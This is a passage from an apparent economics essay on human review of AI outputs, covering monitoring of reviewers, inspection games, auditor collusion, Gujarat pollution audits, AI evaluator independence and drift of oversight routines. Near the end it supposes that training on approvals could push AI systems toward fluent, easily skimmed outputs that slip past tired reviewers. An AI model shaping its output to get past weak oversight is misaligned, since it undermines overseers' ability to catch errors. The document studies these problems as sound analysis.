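Seeing the AI fail during training probably makes a trainee check more carefully by raising her estimate of the error rate, even though her skill and pay haven't changed. This is useful if she had underestimated the risk. But if the AI is wrong only once in a thousand proposals, she will learn this from weeks of faultless output and go back to checking as little as before. A company could exaggerate the risk to keep her alert, but this would work only until she noticed the exaggeration.

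Mitchell and colleagues propose courses that teach people to tell fluent output from correct output and to notice when their attention is flagging. These would address real gaps in knowledge and skill. They also ask organisations to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. A clerk who has learned to notice her attention flagging can do little about it if her manager still expects 200 decisions by five o'clock.

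### Rules that nobody can keep

A written procedure might require the clerk to open the order, the delivery note and the earlier invoices before every approval. Suppose skipping these steps saves her effort worth 50 cents, and her manager discovers one skipped check in a thousand. She is better off following the procedure only if each discovered breach costs her more than 500 dollars. If nobody checks, or breaches have no consequences, she knows what the company wants but has no new reason to do it.

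Unlike a bonus for accuracy, a penalty for breaking a rule about conduct doesn't have to grow as the AI improves, because a skipped check breaks the rule whether or not the payment was wrong. The 500-dollar penalty in the example depends on how often the manager looks and is the same whether the error rate is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. This helps only if the company can tell a skipped check from a completed one.

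Tanzania's medical protocol had the weaker kind of supervision. One doctor told Leonard and Masatu that supervisors came often, but that on a typical visit the supervisor sat in his car with the air conditioning running while staff brought out the logbooks for him to sign. Leonard and Masatu argue that supervisors are less likely to do this when they have the authority to act on what they find. By contrast, naviHealth reportedly set limits on departures from its algorithm and backed them with both measurement and consequences.

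A procedure also loses its force when the workload makes it impossible to follow. At 300 proposals a day, full checks would take ten hours, so every clerk in the office has to skip some.

Once everyone breaks the rule, a breach is no longer evidence of carelessness. Suppose one clerk in ten is careless. While the workload is manageable, a careless clerk breaks the rule on 90 per cent of days and a careful one on 10 per cent. A clerk found in breach is then as likely to be careless as careful, which justifies a closer look. At 300 proposals a day, both kinds of clerk break the rule every day, so the chance that a clerk found in breach is careless is still only one in ten. The manager would have to discipline all his staff or none, and he needs them to clear the queue.

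He may still enforce the rule after a fraud, when he can show that whoever approved the payment had skipped a step. Her colleagues skipped the same step that day but happened not to approve a fraud. They learn from her punishment that the company punishes bad luck. Checking somewhat more carefully would protect them only a little, since they would still be in breach. The procedure also doesn't help them decide which files to skip, which is the choice they really face. Clerks will work that out for themselves, probably by copying one another.

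A narrower rule can be more effective. If new suppliers make up a tenth of the queue and account for most of the risk, the company could require full checks on those 20 proposals, which would take 40 minutes in total, and allow a quick look at the rest. Any clerk could comply on a normal day, so a manager could again learn something about a clerk from a breach.

### What the log records

Software can record much of what a reviewer does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the AI and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They caution that this is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have to meet it as a target.

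A short time on page is strong evidence that someone didn't read the page, but a long time is much weaker evidence that they did. When Ho and colleagues found that most training sessions ended within 10 seconds, they could safely conclude that employees weren't reading, because nobody had told those employees to stay longer. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal is equally strong evidence. But if the clerk's manager starts to query approvals that took less than two minutes, the clerk can open 20 proposals in separate windows, answer suppliers' queries for two minutes and then approve all 20. She would get through 200 proposals with about 20 minutes of waiting, and the log would show two minutes for each.

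The override rate, the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes, is as ambiguous as the approval rate. When the clerk's stops become rare, her manager can't tell from the rate whether the AI has improved or she has given up. If he then expects at least six stops a day, she can pick six small payments to familiar suppliers, hold them overnight and release them in the morning. Holding these payments brings her the fewest complaints, but they are also the least likely to be fraudulent. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they copied the AI's answers to earn a bonus.

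Required comments were harder to fake when writing a sensible note about a file meant reading some of it, but a chatbot can now write the note. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models this problem in academic peer review, where journals ask unpaid experts to assess papers. Each expert can decline, read the paper and write a real report, or submit an AI-written report without reading the paper. Experts differ in how burdensome they find careful reading, and they gain standing from a report that looks convincing.

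Suppose the administration and deadlines of a review take an expert 2 units of effort, a convincing report earns credit worth 5, and careful reading takes anywhere from 0 to 6, spread evenly across 100 experts. If AI-written reports convince nobody, the 50 experts who need less than 3 units to read the paper accept and read it. Once an AI-written report earns 40 per cent of the credit of a real one, the other 50 lose nothing by accepting too. If they do, the journal gets 100 reports, half of them from people who didn't read the paper. At 80 per cent, an expert who skips the reading comes out 2 units ahead. Only the 17 or so experts who need less than 1 unit to read the paper still do better by reading it, so the editor gets twice as many reports as at the start, with about a third as many experts reading the paper.

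The clerk can't decline her files, so the rise in participation doesn't apply to her, but she still faces the choice between reading and producing text. If the company requires her to justify each approval in two sentences, it could end up with 200 fluent justifications a day and less evidence about her work than it had when some of the boxes were empty.

A log is more useful when the activity it records is the main thing the reviewer avoids. Some clerks may avoid opening the file but can't help noticing new bank details once it is open. For them, software that requires opening the file would improve checking. Measures that are hard to satisfy without doing the work also help, such as asking the clerk to enter the delivered quantity before the AI's figure appears, or planting known errors in the queue.

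### Teachers and nurses in Rajasthan

Two field experiments in the Indian district of Udaipur, both involving the charity Seva Mandir, show what attendance monitoring can achieve and what can undo it.

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied mostly single-teacher rural schools run by the charity Seva Mandir. In a randomly chosen half of the schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed enough children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. In the other schools, teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and faced only the threat of dismissal for persistent absence, which the charity seldom carried out.

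Unannounced visits found teachers absent 42 per cent of the time in the ordinary schools and 21 per cent in the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The cameras recorded only presence, so teachers could have turned up for the photographs and done nothing in between, but when visitors found teachers present, those in the camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those elsewhere. The hard part for these teachers was apparently getting to school. For a reviewer, who is at her desk all day, the hard part is often paying attention.

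*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a similar attempt to reduce frequent absence among government nurses at village health centres. Seva Mandir recorded the nurses' presence at a group of centres, and the district's health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees, including by docking their pay. Attendance at first rose sharply compared with centres outside the scheme. After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence didn't count. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect.

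The nurses' early response shows that they could come to work and cared about their pay. The attendance records also kept working, but their link to pay failed because officials could excuse absences and had little to gain from refusing. A formula determined the teachers' pay, and the charity that paid them also wanted the scheme to succeed. Only the nurses had government jobs, so the two experiments differ in more than the power to grant exemptions.

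Approval software can have an equivalent of exempt days. Suppose the company makes clerks open the delivery note before they approve a payment, but lets managers waive this for urgent cases. The clerks' manager is responsible for the length of the queue, so he has most reason to call payments urgent on the busiest days, when clerks are also most tempted to skip the check. The log would record every waiver, but someone above him would have to count them and object.

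### When control weakens willing effort

Controls can also make people less willing to do what they used to do unasked, which economists call crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service.

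Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found a similar reaction in a laboratory game. One player, the worker, had 120 points and could give some to the employer, who received two points for each one given. The employer could either trust the worker to choose the amount or impose a minimum. Workers gave 17.5 points on average when the employer imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when the employer did not. Some workers who would have given far more than 10 points gave exactly 10 when the minimum was imposed.

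*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) later repeated the game four times with 476 people and again found that control reduced the effort workers gave willingly. But this loss usually didn't outweigh what the employer gained by forcing the least generous workers up to the minimum.

Crowding out matters most when willing effort is a large part of the total, and for reviewers of a reliable AI it may be nearly all of it. The clerk's effort is *h + pR*, where *h* comes from her pride in checking, *p* is the AI's error rate and *R* is her reward for accuracy. If *h* is 0.1, *p* is 0.1 per cent and *R* is 5 dollars, her effort is 0.105, and only 0.005 of that comes from the reward. A scheme that doubled *R* but annoyed her enough to cut *h* by a tenth would lower her effort to 0.1.

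Not every control has this effect. The Tanzanian doctors worked harder when a colleague watched, perhaps because they cared about the opinion of someone who could recognise good work. The schoolteachers came to work far more often when their pay depended on it. The day-care fine was small, and a much larger one would presumably have brought parents in on time. How people interpret a control probably matters too. A screen recorder that reports to the manager may offend a clerk who would welcome a colleague's second look at her difficult files.

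Workplaces also differ in how many people already make an effort willingly and might stop. In *Professionalism and the know‐do gap* (2010), Leonard and Masatu classed about 20 per cent of 80 practitioners in Arusha as professionals who gave good care even where nothing rewarded it, and almost half of them worked in the public sector. If the payments company's clerks were similar, a scheme designed to catch the other 80 per cent would also apply to the few who were already opening the files, and might discourage them. The company could reduce that risk by first finding out who they are, but it can't do so from the number of proposals they clear.

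## Auditors and safety teams that depend on those they check

The payments company could appoint an internal auditor to recheck a sample of approvals and find out which clerks open their files. But auditing takes effort too, and the company can't easily see how much the auditor puts in. The auditor also eats lunch with the people under review and may want a job in their department. The company would then have to get the auditor's incentives right as well as the clerks'.

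### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose the clerk approves payments in batches of ten. Skipping the checks on a batch saves her effort worth *c*, and she loses *F* if the auditor catches her. Each audit of a batch takes time and effort worth *k*, and catching a lapse gains the auditor *B*, such as credit with the board. A full check takes the clerk 50 cents' worth of effort per file, so *c* is $5. Let *F* be $50, *k* $20 and *B* $100.

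No fixed pattern of behaviour can last. If the clerk always checked, the auditor would stop auditing. She would then start skipping checks, the auditor would come back, and she would return to checking. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing. If the auditor examines a share *a* of the batches, skipping the checks costs the clerk *aF* on average and saves her *c*. These are equal when

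*a = c/F*,

which is 10 per cent here. If she skips the checks on a share *l* of the batches, an audit brings in *lB* on average and costs *k*. These are equal when

*l = k/B*,

which is 20 per cent.

If the company doubles the clerk's penalty to 100 dollars, the audit rate halves to 5 per cent, but the lapse rate stays at 20 per cent because it does not depend on *F*. The company spends less on audits, and unnoticed lapses rise from 18 to 19 per cent of all batches. To reduce lapses, the company has to change the auditor's costs or rewards. If software cut the cost of an audit to 10 dollars, or a catch were worth 200 dollars to the auditor, the lapse rate would fall to 10 per cent. If a catch were worth less than 20 dollars, the auditor would never audit and the clerk would skip every check.

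Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that people miss this result because they treat a rational opponent like the weather. Staying at home doesn't affect the rain, but drivers who slow down give the police less reason to patrol. Tsebelis called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Tsebelis (1990) concluded that under a wide variety of conditions harsher penalties don't change the crime rate at equilibrium.

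Reaching equilibrium can take time, though. A clerk who hears that the penalty has doubled will probably be careful for a while, and lapses will return only as the auditor keeps finding nothing and checks less often. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the result with evolutionary game theory, which follows how behaviour changes over time.

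The result also depends on the auditor deciding each time whether an audit is worthwhile. Suppose instead that the company commits to auditing 11 per cent of batches at random, whatever it has found so far. Skipping the checks then costs the clerk 5.50 dollars on average and saves her 5, so she checks every batch. Doubling the penalty now helps, because the company can get the same compliance from half as many audits. But the commitment is hard to keep. Once every clerk complies, the auditor finds nothing month after month, and somebody will propose cutting the audit budget. Companies that test their reviewers at random will be tempted to cut those tests for the same reason.

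Clerks can also exploit a fixed audit budget if they can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. In the simplest case, the auditor has one visit for two weeks, and the penalty for a lapse equals the gain from one that goes unnoticed. The auditor should visit in week one only a third of the time, because after a week-one visit the clerk can safely skip her checks in week two. If the auditor does not commit to this random schedule, the clerk also skips her week-one checks a third of the time. If the auditor does commit to it, the clerk lapses only in week two, and only if the visit has already happened.

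The board, which bears the cost of missed frauds, is a better choice to commit to an audit rate than an auditor whose bonus depends on catches. An auditor who gains only from catching people would rather not deter them. At an audit rate just above 10 per cent, the clerk always checks, so the auditor spends about 2 dollars a batch and catches nobody. At a rate just below 10 per cent, the clerk never checks, and the auditor catches one lapse in ten and makes a net gain of about 8 dollars a batch. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* also finds counter-intuitive effects when the inspector can commit first.

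A continuing relationship can partly replace a formal commitment. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a principal who cannot commit to random inspections. This principal gets the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the agent admits to a problem and pays a fine. The principal would do better if it could commit to random inspections.

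### The price of silence

So far, the auditor has reported every lapse, but Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor gains more by keeping quiet. In his model, the supervisor gathers information and sits between the principal and the agent. At the payments company, the board is the principal, the auditor is the supervisor, and the clerks' manager, who is responsible for how they work, is the agent.

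In Tirole's example, a production engineer examines a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The principal sees that the pieces arrive but not whether they are faulty. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and can't make side deals, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the principal can safely base the worker's pay on the report. If side deals are possible, the worker has a reason to offer the engineer a favour for leaving out faults. Even a small favour is enough, because the engineer loses nothing by leaving them out. Making the engineer's pay depend on the report doesn't help, because the two of them can agree on whichever report brings in the most money and share it. In this extreme case, the principal learns nothing from the engineer and might as well not employ one.

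A principal can sometimes buy honesty by offering more than the agent would. Let *D* be what the agent loses if the supervisor reports the evidence. The agent would then give up anything up to *D* to prevent the report. A favour that costs the agent a dollar may be worth less than a dollar to the supervisor, so let *δ* be the fraction of its value that gets through. The supervisor will report only if the reward for doing so, *W*, satisfies

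*W > δD*.

If a report of skipped checks would cost the clerks' manager a 10,000-dollar bonus, and favours keep half their value (*δ* = 0.5), the auditor must gain more than 5,000 dollars by reporting it. Doubling the manager's penalty doubles the value of the favours he would give for silence, so the board would also have to double the auditor's reward. The board could instead lower *δ* by making favours harder to give. This assumes that the auditor can hide evidence but can't invent it. If auditors can invent evidence, a large reward for reports tempts them to make false accusations or threaten to make them.

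Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to be something other than money. The manager can answer the auditor's requests promptly, praise the audit to the finance director, or tell him about a job opening. The manager can also stop after an unfavourable report, which would make next year's audit slow and unpleasant. Neither has to propose a deal or even think of the arrangement as one. Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and those higher up found it very hard to learn what was happening on the shop floor.

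Long relationships make such understandings easier to sustain, because each side can return a favour later. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and some civil services rotate their staff.

Collusion can also begin before there is any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. At the payments company, the manager might persuade the auditor to visit in a quiet week or to leave urgent payments out of the sample. The auditor could then write a truthful report that misses the problem.

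One remedy is to make the auditor's rewards depend on some independent sign of quality. The company could cut the auditor's pay whenever a fraud is found in a batch the auditor had passed. But frauds are rare and surface late, so the company would learn more by having someone else recheck some of the same files.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. As safeguards, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could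 lose its licence. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

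- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges couldn't audit these plants themselves, so they had no business there to lose.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

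Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The table's last three figures for the new rules combine the average under the old rules with the estimated effect of the change.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
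| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average emissions six months after the last audits, in standard deviations from the colleges' average | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Readings within the limit at that time | 57% | 60% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Most of the invented readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

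Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors therefore can't explain the change. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the low readings under the old rules were the result of their incentives.

More honest audits also led to cleaner plants. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of less water pollution. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the small rise in the share of readings within the limit could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than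 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together and later added accuracy pay for every auditor in the scheme. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. This suggests that accuracy pay had some effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time. The changes may also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable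 despite the repeat readings. Auditors could also keep the higher fee and invent the numbers as before if nobody repeated the readings.

A separate part of the experiment tested a simpler remedy, using retired staff from the regulator to increase government inspections from roughly two to four a year per plant. In a report for the funder 3ie, Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave preliminary results showing that the regulator cited more violations at these plants, but their pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

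Two years may be too short a test, because the colleges might eventually start to collude with the auditors, and then somebody would have to check the colleges. The reform appeared to be worth its cost while it lasted. The researchers tentatively estimated that it cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### Safety teams and outside evaluators

Companies that develop the most capable AI models employ their own safety staff, and several also let outside organisations test models before release. The safety staff depend on these companies for their jobs, and the outside organisations depend on them for access to the models.

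Suppose the head of product appraises the leader of a safety team. A finding that delays a release could do the head of product a lot of harm, especially if a competitor is about to launch, so *D* is large. The head of product also controls the safety leader's career prospects, which most people value almost in full, so *δ* is close to 1. By Tirole's condition, the company would need to offer a very large reward for reporting, but it may offer none. Having someone with no stake in the release do the appraisal would lower *δ* without the company paying a bonus.

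Research on credit ratings suggests that separation of this kind can work within one firm. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of a single rating agency, where an internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The same employer paid both teams, so working inside a company needn't make someone's judgement unreliable.

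In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that internal audit departments may have some independence from product teams, but consider this too little to provide credible assurance without outside auditors. They also know of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. Without such assessments, outsiders can't tell how often, if at all, safety teams soften their findings.

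Outside evaluators don't report to the developer, but they need its permission to test its next model. They seldom get more than a few weeks for testing, and sometimes only days. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, under individually negotiated and confidential contracts, and can influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. This pressure can arise without any threat from the developer.

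Evaluators also depend on developers for part of their funding, with the rest coming from charitable sources. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the results, but point out that an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Credit ratings again offer some evidence. Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

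Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would stop them depending on developers for money, but they would still need developers to give them access to models. Plants under the new rules in Gujarat had to use the auditor they were assigned, and the regulator could close plants that didn't submit an audit. An AI evaluator funded entirely by charity still can't evaluate a model if the developer declines to share it.

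Some rules are beginning to address both problems. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluators founded in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits pay that depends on what they find.

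Brundage and colleagues would go further. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, people who move between auditors and developers to observe a cooling-off period, and auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but so few companies build the most capable models that a specialist auditor could easily exceed it. They suggest insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and large business customers as alternative sources of payment. Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these options because there is so little evidence about them, but they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

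Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would probably get more work if audits became common. The argument still deserves to be taken seriously, since it matches what happened in Gujarat, but their stake in it is a reason to want evidence from AI audits themselves.

The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandal at Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. But its inspectors would have incentives of their own. If they gain little by exposing a poor audit, or hope to work for an audit firm later, the inspection game is repeated one level up. The American reform also let companies keep hiring their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour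 of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

AI audits would also be harder to repeat than those in Gujarat, where a second laboratory can measure the same chimney a fortnight later with the same equipment. A second evaluator of an AI model may get different results because the developer has updated the model, or because the first evaluator left some of the prompts and settings out of the report. Paying auditors for agreement with a repeat test would then partly reward luck.

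### What insiders know

Independent auditors usually know less about a system than the people closest to it. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's training data or internal workings, and have a fraction of developers' computing power and staff. They find it difficult to match the depth of an internal safety team's work.

A safety team that holds back some of its findings can still be more useful than an honest outsider. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. The internal team finds 80 of them and reports half, while an outside evaluator finds 30 and reports them all. The board learns of 40 faults from the team and 30 from the evaluator. The comparison reverses if the team reports fewer than 30 of its 80 findings, and the board can't tell whether this has happened, because it never sees the faults the team left out.

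Insiders can also raise a problem sooner. An engineer on the safety team can object while colleagues are still designing a feature and it is easy to change. An evaluator who gets the finished model a week before release can only recommend a delay. Product teams are also more likely to show unfinished work to someone they trust. The same goodwill can make an auditor reluctant to report a problem, but an organisation that breaks up every friendly relationship to prevent collusion may also lose early warnings.

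Choosing outside auditors also involves a trade-off between experience and independence. Many people who understand the most capable models used to work for the companies that build them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest that where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. Duflo and colleagues similarly allow that financial auditors might do better with assignments longer than a year, because they need time to learn a client's books.

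An organisation can still draw on its safety team's knowledge of a model while making it riskier for the team to stay silent about problems. The team would test the model, and an outside body that doesn't depend on the organisation for business would repeat a random sample of the tests. The outside body wouldn't need to know the model as well as the team does, but it would need the exact version the team tested and a full record of how the team tested it. It could then catch false results, but not problems the team had chosen not to test for.

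## How oversight routines erode over time

Suppose the payments company starts with a manageable queue and a procedure that clerks can follow, and they open every file. Three years later they open one in ten, though the written procedure hasn't changed. Safety researchers call it drift when practice gradually moves away from procedure without anyone deciding that it should.

### The truce inside a routine

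Organisation researchers use the word "routine" for any repeated pattern of work, such as approving a payment. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine. The "ostensive" aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they explain the job to a newcomer or justify what they did. The "performative" aspect is what particular people do at particular times and places. People are guided by the pattern, but they also maintain or alter it through what they do. If a clerk approves a payment without checking the delivery note on one busy Friday, everyone still regards that as an exception. If she and her colleagues skip the check most days, new clerks learn that the job is to look at the delivery note only when something seems odd. By then both the practice and people's idea of the routine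 have changed, and only the written procedure still describes the old one.

Routines also limit conflict. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, described a routine as a truce between people whose interests differ. In the payments office, clerks might open files only for new suppliers, which leaves them time for queries. The purchasing department gets its payments out the same day, and the manager meets his targets. They may never have discussed this arrangement, but each would lose something if it ended.

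A new manager who orders the clerks to open every delivery note again reopens the settled question of who bears the burden of checking. Suppliers' queries go unanswered, purchasing waits longer, or the company hires another clerk. The order also implies that last year's approvals were careless, so whoever signed them off has a reason to resist it. People can agree that the check would catch fraud and still oppose it because it would leave them worse off.

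Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of ‘Old’ Evolutionary Economics*, draws on the economist John R. Commons to explain why such arguments are hard to settle within an office. Local practices tend to be vague about who can demand what from whom, because nobody has to spell it out until there is a dispute. People then have to state their claims, and someone with more authority has to choose between them. The clerks' manager may not have that authority over purchasing.

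There is little direct evidence about truces. Lorenz points out that Nelson and Winter gave the idea only five pages and that later research concentrated on how routines save thought. Zbaracki and Bergen's *When Truces Collapse* (2010) did examine truces, by following price changes at a manufacturing firm. The sales and marketing groups understood the market differently, which caused no trouble during minor price changes, but major changes brought their conflict over information and interests into the open.

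If checking works the same way, it is easier to lose than to restore. Clerks can abandon a check one file at a time, and no single omission is big enough to start an argument, but a manager who wants to restore the check has to ask clerks to resume all of it at once.

### Three explanations of drift

The best-known accounts of drift come from studies of accidents and hazardous work, and they disagree about what moves.

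Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". On her account, managers were following NASA's official process for accepting risks, not knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule, and the standard loosened through that process.

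Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how practice moved away from the written rules before two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Each group involved had adapted the rules to its daily work in ways that made sense locally. The helicopter crews, for instance, habitually stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters in the area didn't use. Snook calls this movement away from the rules "practical drift". It did no visible harm while the groups had little to do with one another. When they suddenly depended on one another, each expected the others to be following the written rules.

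*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes two pressures on everyday work. Managers try to avoid financial failure, and staff try to avoid an intolerable workload. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit of what is safe, which people usually can't see until they have crossed it. Rasmussen added that extra safeguards can hide this movement, because when people neglect one safeguard, the others usually still prevent an accident.

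Under each of these accounts, the payments company would look for drift in a different place. If Vaughan's applies, minutes of past meetings will show the limit for unchecked payments being raised from 1,000 dollars to 5,000 and then to 20,000, each time because the previous limit had caused no losses. Stricter penalties for breaking the rules wouldn't help, since nobody broke them. If Snook's applies, the clerks may have stopped checking changes to bank details because they think another team telephones suppliers to confirm them, while that team has stopped telephoning because it thinks the clerks check. The company would find this only by following a payment through both teams. Rasmussen's account is the closest to the economics of hidden effort. It predicts that checks will disappear where they take the most time and their absence is least visible, and that a safety campaign will counter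 this only while somebody keeps it up.

A common objection to all such accounts is that they rely on hindsight. Investigators start from a disaster and look back for departures from procedure, but they would probably find departures in organisations that never had a disaster too. If nine departments in ten had drifted and drift had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find drift in about 90 per cent of the departments that had accidents. Some departures from procedure are also improvements, and nobody investigates those. Vaughan reduced the problem by reconstructing the engineers' decisions in order, using what they knew at the time, but she was still studying a case that ended in an explosion. To test whether drift is common or dangerous, researchers have to measure practice over time in organisations they chose for reasons other than an accident.

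### A quiet record

One part of the story doesn't depend on accident reports, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's proposals are wrong and the clerk catches 10 per cent of the errors. The chance that she notices an error in any one proposal is 0.1 per cent. The chance that she notices none in 1,000 proposals, which is a week's work, is

*(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%*.

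The table shows how the chance of a quiet week depends on the catch rate when the error rate stays at 1 per cent.

| Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 (average) | Chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 37% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 61% |
| 2.5% | 9.75 | 78% |

When clerks report few or no AI errors in a week, their manager may conclude that the AI is reliable and that they can spend less time on each file. If this halves the catch rate to 5 per cent, such weeks become more likely, and the next one seems to justify another cut in checking time.

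He wrongly assumes that the clerk would have noticed any errors. Suppose he initially thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If he knows that the clerk catches only 10 per cent of errors, a week with no reported errors should make him 71 per cent confident in the lower rate. If he believes that she catches 90 per cent, the same week will make him more than 99.9 per cent confident.

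The clerk can make a similar mistake about her own work. In the earlier dollar example, she chooses an effort of 0.5 when the error rate is 1 per cent and she gains 50 dollars from each correct output. She then catches half the errors, or five a week on average. If she doesn't allow for the ones she missed, she will conclude that the error rate is 0.5 per cent and cut her effort to 0.25. The following week she finds two or three errors and cuts her effort again. By the fifth week she is catching about 3 per cent of errors, although neither the AI nor her pay has changed.

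Missed errors can break this cycle when they come to light, as some wrong payments do weeks later, but only if someone traces them back to the approval and counts them. Otherwise, the company learns about its catch rate only when a loss is too large to overlook.

The AI might also adapt to careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond to them. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it.

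### Hand-washing in hospitals

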